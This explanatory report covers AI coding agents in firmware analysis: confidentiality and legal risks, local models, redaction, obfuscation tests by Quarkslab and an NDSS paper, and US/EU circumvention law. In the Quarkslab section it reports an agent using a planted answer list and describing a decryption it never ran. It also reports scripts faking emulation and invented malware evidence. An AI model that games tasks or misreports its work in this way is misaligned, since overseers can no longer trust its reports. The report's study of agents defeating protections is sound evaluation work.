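The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also have economic value because it isn't generally known. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires steps to keep the information secret that are reasonable under the circumstances. Neither law requires perfect secrecy, and companies routinely share secrets with suppliers under contracts that restrict their use.

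In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court wrote that a person who reveals a trade secret to others who have no duty to protect it loses the property right. The case concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a government agency, so it doesn't settle whether uploading code to a model provider has the same effect. A court would probably look at the provider's contract, the account settings and the code owner's rules for its staff.

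The choice of account could therefore matter a great deal. A manufacturer that uses a business service with confidentiality and no-training terms can argue that it took reasonable measures. Someone who pastes the same code into the unpaid Gemini API ignores a direct warning not to submit confidential material, and an opponent could cite that as evidence of carelessness, though it would not automatically end trade secret protection.

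Under the US act, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a trade secret, so an independent researcher who lawfully bought a router and examined its public firmware may owe the manufacturer no duty of secrecy. However, a contractor who received unreleased firmware under a confidentiality agreement has a duty to keep it secret.

An agreement covering the code can prohibit uploading it, even if the provider deletes it immediately and it remains a trade secret. Many agreements limit who may receive the material or require approval for each new supplier. Businesses told Anthropic that adding a data supplier could mean notifying all their customers and updating contracts. A contractor should therefore check whether the agreement permits using an outside model, since a provider's promise not to train on the code doesn't grant that permission.

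Firmware often includes code from several owners, such as a chip maker's drivers, and each licence may have its own limits. The EU's Software Directive (2009/24/EC) lets people decompile a program to make another one work with it, but they may pass on what they learn to others only when that is necessary for the same purpose. The directive predates AI agents and doesn't specify whether a model provider counts as one of the "others".

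Export controls apply only to some code, such as code in certain military, aerospace or encryption products. The US Export Administration Regulations count sending controlled software out of the country as an export. They also cover showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States, but not showing them object code, the compiled form. Firmware is object code, but a decompiler's output looks more like source code, so it is unclear how the rule applies to an agent's requests.

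The regulations exempt some encrypted transfers, provided that only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt them. A company that relies on this exemption for cloud storage can't assume it also covers code sent to a cloud model, because the model's provider has to process readable text.

Companies also need to check where a provider stores and processes their code. Google's terms for the paid Gemini API allow temporary storage in any country where Google or its agents have facilities. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, but for seven of them it may process the text outside the region. It charges 10% extra for regional service with newer models. Regional service doesn't by itself restrict which nationalities have access to the data.

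### Running the model locally

Running an open-weight model locally avoids all of these questions about the provider, because no provider receives the code. The best open-weight models are good enough for serious work, since Kimi K3 matched the best human analysts on two small programs. But they are hard to run locally because they are so large. Kimi K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A high-end consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory.

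For a single PC, Geudens recommends a graphics card with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 30 gigabytes of free disk space. This setup runs Qwen3.8 27B, an 18-gigabyte download. The larger Qwen3-Coder-Next takes about 52 gigabytes and suits a machine with several cards or a large shared memory. Nvidia launched its 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 at $1,999 in 2025, and it has often sold for more, so a complete PC costs several thousand dollars.

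The context has to fit in memory along with the model. Geudens sets the context window to 65,536 tokens and suggests half of that if memory runs short. In the router example, looking for one flaw involved about 270,000 characters, or 90,000 tokens at three characters per token. That is too much for the window, even though the model file fits on the card.

In *Large Workflows with Local LLMs*, Haubris (2026) reports that when larger binaries filled the context window, local models began to misname functions or repeat failing tool calls endlessly. Haubris wrote software that splits the work into small tasks with time limits, and tried it on one binary with more than 700 functions and another with more than 10,000. The models for its example scripts fit on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory. The software made jobs of this size possible on local hardware, but Haubris doesn't report how many of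 the new names were correct.

Gemma's work in the D-Link session seemed similar in quality. It at first defended a wrong answer about the input filter, but later found that the filter could write past the end of a 4,096-byte buffer. A small local model can therefore find real flaws, but its conclusions need more checking than those of the strongest cloud models.

A company can also run a large open-weight model on private or rented servers, so the model's maker never receives the code. If the servers are rented, the company still has to trust their owner. Eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each would hold a 500-gigabyte model, with some room for its context. At an assumed rent of $3 per accelerator per hour, the eight would cost $24 an hour, or $960 for a 40-hour week. Buying the servers avoids having to trust another owner but costs far more at the start.

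Running a model locally also doesn't prevent the agent program from using the internet. Haubris found that models tried to guess the names of tools they had not been given, so its software checks every call against a list before running it and has no built-in way to run shell commands. A firewall that blocks the analysis machine from the internet would give stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on the agent program.

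### Removing secrets and sending less

An analyst who needs a cloud model can remove the secrets before uploading the firmware image. A simple method is to copy the image and replace each password or key with a marker of the same length, so that nothing else moves. The agent should have access only to this copy, because it could recover the secrets from the original.

Finding every secret is harder than replacing it. For example, a program might hide the password "admin" by combining each byte with the hexadecimal number 5A using exclusive or (XOR). The stored text is then `;>734`, which a search for common passwords will miss. But the agent receives both this text and the function that decodes it, so a capable model can work out the password.

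Automatic tools can help redact readable text before it is sent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI released an open-weight model that redacts personal information, such as names and bank account numbers. Because the model is open-weight, it can run before any data leaves the machine. But these tools may miss a firmware key, which can be an unlabeled row of raw bytes that looks like any other data.

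A stricter filter could remove everything that looks random, but it would also remove evidence. For example, AES encryption uses a standard table in which each of the 256 possible byte values appears once. Analysts use this table to recognise AES, but the filter would remove it because its entropy is as high as that of random data. Without the table, the agent might not be able to identify the encryption.

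Replacing secrets with markers can hide the flaw an agent is looking for. If every router of one model has the same password, an agent that sees only markers can't report how weak the password is. Using the same marker wherever the same secret occurs at least lets the agent notice when two programs share a secret. In the SonicWall experiment, replacing the keys would have made the task impossible because Claude needed them to decrypt the image.

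Sending only selected functions discloses less code and is easier to review. In the router example, one function and three helpers come to 4,000 characters, which a person can read before sending. But the model can't fetch any other code, so it may miss a check in another file, such as the filter in the D-Link session.

A local model could search the firmware first and choose which functions to send to a stronger cloud model. This limits how much code leaves the machine, but a small local model may overlook the function that matters and leave it out of the cloud model's analysis. For unreleased firmware under a strict confidentiality agreement, sending even a few functions may be unacceptable, in which case the analysis has to stay local.

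If a working password has gone to a provider, the owner should replace it without waiting for the retention period to end. Replacing a company server password is easy, but a key built into every device already sold may be impossible to replace. Such a key therefore needs the most protection before a session starts.

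## Do agents make it easier to tamper with other people's firmware?

Agents make it easier to understand and edit firmware, and attackers can use the same ones as honest analysts. But an attacker still has to get the altered firmware onto the device, which may take a signing key, access to the update system or the device itself. In tests from late 2025 and 2026, techniques that hide how a program works slowed agents down and sometimes misled them, but usually didn't stop them.

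### Which steps agents make cheaper

| Goal | Work an agent can reduce | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a licence check | Finding and changing the check, and testing the result in an emulator | Getting the device to accept unsigned firmware |
| Disable a safety or emissions limit | Finding where the code applies the limit | Testing on the real machine, and getting access to it |
| Copy a protected design | Most of the analysis and much of the rewriting | Getting a readable copy of the firmware, and building the hardware |
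| Spread firmware with a hidden function | Writing the function and fitting it into the image | Signing the image and delivering it to other people's devices |

Bypassing a licence check often means changing a single decision in the code, and leading models make that kind of edit reliably in small programs. But if the paid feature runs on the manufacturer's server, editing the device's firmware can't unlock it.

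A safety or emissions limit is harder to remove, because a second controller or a mechanical part may enforce the same limit. An emulator that doesn't simulate the engine can't show how the edited firmware will affect the engine. Someone who skips testing on real hardware could endanger people who know nothing about the change.

Agents probably save the most work for someone copying a design, which requires no signature and no access to anyone else's device. According to InfoQ, developers use REA to investigate how applications implement specific features, and a company could do the same with a rival's product. Encryption may not keep the firmware unreadable, as Claude's work on the SonicWall image showed. The company would still have to test the result, since models introduce errors when they reconstruct code.

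The hardest steps in adding hidden functions to other people's firmware are signing the modified firmware and delivering it. An agent can't work out a manufacturer's private key, but it may find a flaw that makes the key unnecessary, as Claude did with the Elgato lamp.

### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

The best-documented edits by agents are demonstrations rather than attacks. Strzaliński changed an old Atari game, and the security engineer who altered the webcam and the lamp owned both. The webcam is the most worrying example, because a spy would want a camera that records with its light off. That example shows that an agent can do the technical work, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used one against a stranger.

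To confirm an agent-assisted attack, investigators would need the altered firmware from a victim's device and evidence that an agent helped make it, such as a saved conversation. Evidence of the agent's help is hard to get because a changed byte looks the same whether a person or an agent chose it. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody is using agents for these attacks.

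### Quarkslab's tests of obfuscation

Manufacturers can obfuscate a program, which means rewriting its code to be harder to analyse without changing what it does. In early 2026, a customer told the security company Quarkslab that language models had made obfuscation useless. Quarkslab, which develops such protections, spent a couple of weeks testing the claim with Claude Code. It used Claude Opus 4.6 in most sessions and Opus 5 in the later ones.

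The targets were two small stripped programs for AArch64 processors. One contained three short pieces of text, and the other contained six encrypted ones and printed each only if the user supplied its identifier. Quarkslab compiled both programs with different amounts of protection, from none to all it had available, and asked the agent to recover the text and write a script that could repeat the recovery.

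The protections included three common kinds of obfuscation. Control-flow flattening breaks a function into pieces and sends them all through a central dispatcher, which hides their order. An opaque predicate is a condition that always gives the same result but looks as if it could be true or false. Mixed Boolean arithmetic replaces a simple value with a complicated expression. As a simplified example, if x is one byte, (x OR 255) AND 72 seems to depend on x but always equals 72, the code for the letter H.

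The agent worked in a sandbox without asking for permission, and it could debug, emulate and patch the programs. On protected code it took about 45 minutes on average, so Quarkslab set a limit of 80 minutes. Quarkslab counted a protection as successful if the agent ran out of time, gave up or settled on a wrong answer.

Quarkslab saw the agent bypass every protection and never undo one. The agent usually found the code that decoded the text, copied it into Python and ran it. If the code was too complicated to copy, the agent ran the program in an emulator. In one session, it noticed that the variable in an expression like the one above didn't affect the result, so it recovered the text without following the rest of the program.

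Quarkslab concludes from this that agents haven't really broken obfuscation. That is a generous reading, since an attacker who wants the hidden text doesn't care whether the code became readable. Quarkslab also doesn't report a success rate for each protection or any monetary costs, so the tests can't show which protection works best.

Some of the correct answers weren't real successes either. In one session, the agent found a list of answers that Quarkslab had left in its workspace, then described a decryption it had never run. Several of its scripts supposedly emulated the program but only printed the answer. The 45-minute average is hard to interpret without knowing how many such runs it includes.

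Misleading the agent worked better than blocking it. Some versions of the protected program checked whether they were running in a debugger or an emulator by reading files and testing permissions in ways that can look suspicious. The agent repeatedly called the program malware and sometimes invented evidence. This mistake only wastes a thief's time, but an honest auditor who believed the agent might accuse a manufacturer of spying.

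Quarkslab proposes making the hidden text depend on where the program runs. If a program simply stops when it detects an emulator, an agent can find that check and remove it. Quarkslab's design would instead make the result of the check part of the decryption key. Suppose the correct key is 90 and the program stores the letter H as 18, because 90 XOR 18 is 72, the code for H. If an emulator changes the key to 91, the program produces 73, the code for I. Nothing crashes, so the agent may not realise that the answer is wrong.

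The proposal does not include test results for the complete design. Someone who owns the device may also be able to run the program on it instead of in an emulator, although the checks look for debuggers too.

### Protections in contest programs

In a 2026 NDSS workshop paper, *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues compared more kinds of protection. They used 24 Linux programs from 2025 hacking contests. Each program checks whether the user has entered the right input. They gave the latest agents available in December 2025 up to three attempts at each program, and excluded runs in which an agent had looked up a published solution.

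ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19 of the 24 programs (79%), Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 15 (63%), and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 14 (58%). Claude Code and Codex then tried all the programs again without a decompiler. Across all the runs, 21 programs were solved by at least one agent.

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Code that stays packed until the program runs | In one program, every agent recovered the code and solved the task in 32 to 46 minutes |
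| A check that stops the program under a debugger | Agents patched out the check, but only ChatGPT solved the whole task, in 34 minutes |
| A custom virtual machine with its own instructions | Agents solved six of eight such programs |
| A decoy function that never runs | In one program, only Claude Code without a decompiler succeeded, in 11 minutes |
| Constants that suggest the wrong encryption method | Only ChatGPT succeeded, in 135 minutes |

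Three programs were too hard for every agent. One ran WebAssembly, a standard portable code format, on an engine modified to scramble the meanings of the instruction codes. The agents kept assuming the standard meanings, while people who solved it could consult the original engine's public source code. Another was so hard to debug that no agent found a way to watch it run.

The three programs were very hard for people too. They stopped nearly all the human teams, with solve rates of 3.5%, 0.4% and 0%, so they aren't examples of protections that work specifically against language models. Since each program posed a different puzzle, the experiment can't isolate how much any protection contributed.

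Code that confuses decompilers seems to offer little protection. For 20 of the 24 programs, removing the decompiler didn't change which agents succeeded. Three programs became solvable for an agent that had failed before, and one became unsolvable. With so few attempts, these changes could be chance, but the agents could evidently work from disassembly.

Neither test used firmware. An agent may do worse when it can't run the code. Claude got around Quarkslab's obfuscation mainly by running the program, and much microcontroller firmware won't run in an emulator. But the models tested are now out of date, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved most of SRE-Bench, which includes many protected programs. A manufacturer should expect obfuscation to delay attackers, and should not give all its devices a shared secret that would compromise every one of them if an agent found it.

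### Audits, repair and unsupported devices

The same abilities help people who have a right to examine or change a device. Security teams can audit more firmware, as Microsoft did with open-source bootloaders. An agent can also work out how a device exchanges data with other equipment, so that another company can make its product compatible.

Devices without support from their makers may benefit most from agents. The owner of a D-Link drive like the one in clearbluejar's session could use an agent to help fix its flaw. However, an attacker could use an agent to understand the same flaw and take over drives without altering their firmware.

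Owners can install a change more easily than a remote attacker because they can back up the device's memory, press its buttons and open its case. Most of the obstacles that agents don't remove therefore affect attackers more than owners, although secure boot can block both. Manufacturers have a larger advantage than owners because they hold the source code and the signing key.

### US law on bypassing locks

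Section 1201 of the US copyright code, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121*, forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on a firmware image. Bypassing includes removing or disabling the measure. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that this law affects security research and product repair because so many devices contain software.

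The law separately forbids supplying tools or services that are designed or marketed mainly for bypassing such measures. A general coding agent probably doesn't fit that description, but a service advertised for removing licence checks might.

Some exceptions are permanent. A lawful user of a program may bypass a lock to learn what another program needs in order to work with it. Security testers may do so with permission from the owner or operator of the computer. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress also adopts temporary exemptions. The current ones, in the Federal Register (2024), took effect on 28 October 2024, and several apply to firmware:

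- Owners of routers may bypass a lock to run other lawfully obtained software.
- Owners of consumer devices may do so for diagnosis, maintenance or repair, but "repair" means restoring the device to its original or authorised specifications.
- The vehicle exemption covers diagnosis, repair and lawful modification. It is no defence against transport or environmental rules, so it doesn't excuse disabling an emissions control.
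- The medical device exemption covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair.
- Security researchers may test a device they lawfully acquired, in good faith and in a setting designed to avoid harm. They can still be liable under computer crime law.

These exemptions lift only the ban on bypassing a lock. They are no defence against other copyright claims or against the ban on supplying tools, so an owner may have the right to unlock a device but find nobody who can legally supply a tool to do it. An agent could change this by writing the tool on the owner's computer, although a court might have to decide whether the agent's provider had supplied it.

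The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) covers the next set of exemptions, which will run from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October 2026, the Office announced that it plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical devices. The medical device exemption drew substantial opposition, so it will go through a full review, with comments due between December and March. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that a federal appeals court rejected a challenge from two industry groups and ruled that using copyrighted software to repair medical devices is fair use.

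### EU law on decompilation

The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) gives the rights holder control over copying, altering and distributing a program. A lawful user may still observe and test the program while running it, and a contract can't remove this right.

Decompiling is more restricted. The directive permits it only when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with the original, and only for the parts needed to do that. An agent that decompiled all 1,500 functions of a router's web server to learn one message format would probably exceed this limit. Anyone may use the ideas behind a program, but a rival may not use information from decompiling to write a program with substantially similar code.

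In *Top System* (2021), the EU's highest court ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. The purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires and must respect any conditions in the contract. The ruling could help someone repair abandoned firmware, but a security flaw may not count as such an error if the device otherwise works normally. The EU Software Directive has no separate exception for security research.

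### Permission to analyse, modify and distribute

People who are allowed to read firmware aren't always allowed to change it, and those allowed to change their own copy are rarely allowed to share the modified version.

| What the owner does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse firmware | May bypass a lock for interoperability, repair or good-faith security research | May study the running program, and decompile it for interoperability or error correction |
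| Modify their own copy | May bypass a lock to repair a consumer device or run other software on a router | May alter it where normal use requires this, subject to the contract |
| Distribute modified copies | The exemptions don't cover this | Needs the rights holder's permission |
| Distribute a tool for bypassing locks | Mostly illegal, with exceptions for interoperability and security testing | Illegal if this is the tool's only intended purpose |

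Suppose an owner uses an agent to fix an abandoned router and wants to post the repaired firmware image online. The repair may be legal, but the image is mostly the manufacturer's code, and the exceptions for repair don't cover publishing it. Posting only the changed bytes would copy much less of that code, but in the United States it could still count as supplying a bypass tool if the change disables a lock.

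### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include devices that run firmware. Under its *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report security problems began on 11 September 2026.

The act's first annex requires products to protect their programs against changes "not authorised by the user" (European Union, 2024). Because this refers to the user and not the manufacturer, it doesn't obviously require manufacturers to lock owners out. A manufacturer that uses secure boot to meet the requirement may still lock them out.

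NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says manufacturers must now report severe incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. TechTarget says severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product, so a hidden function in a router's official firmware would qualify. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the reporting deadline is 24 hours and that the European Commission published guidance in July. The guidance isn't binding, but regulators are likely to follow it.

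According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, products sold before 11 December 2027 generally fall under the act's full rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duty covers products of any age and continues after support ends, but the duty to deal with vulnerabilities ends when support does. The maker of an abandoned router may therefore have to report that attackers are exploiting a flaw without having to fix it.
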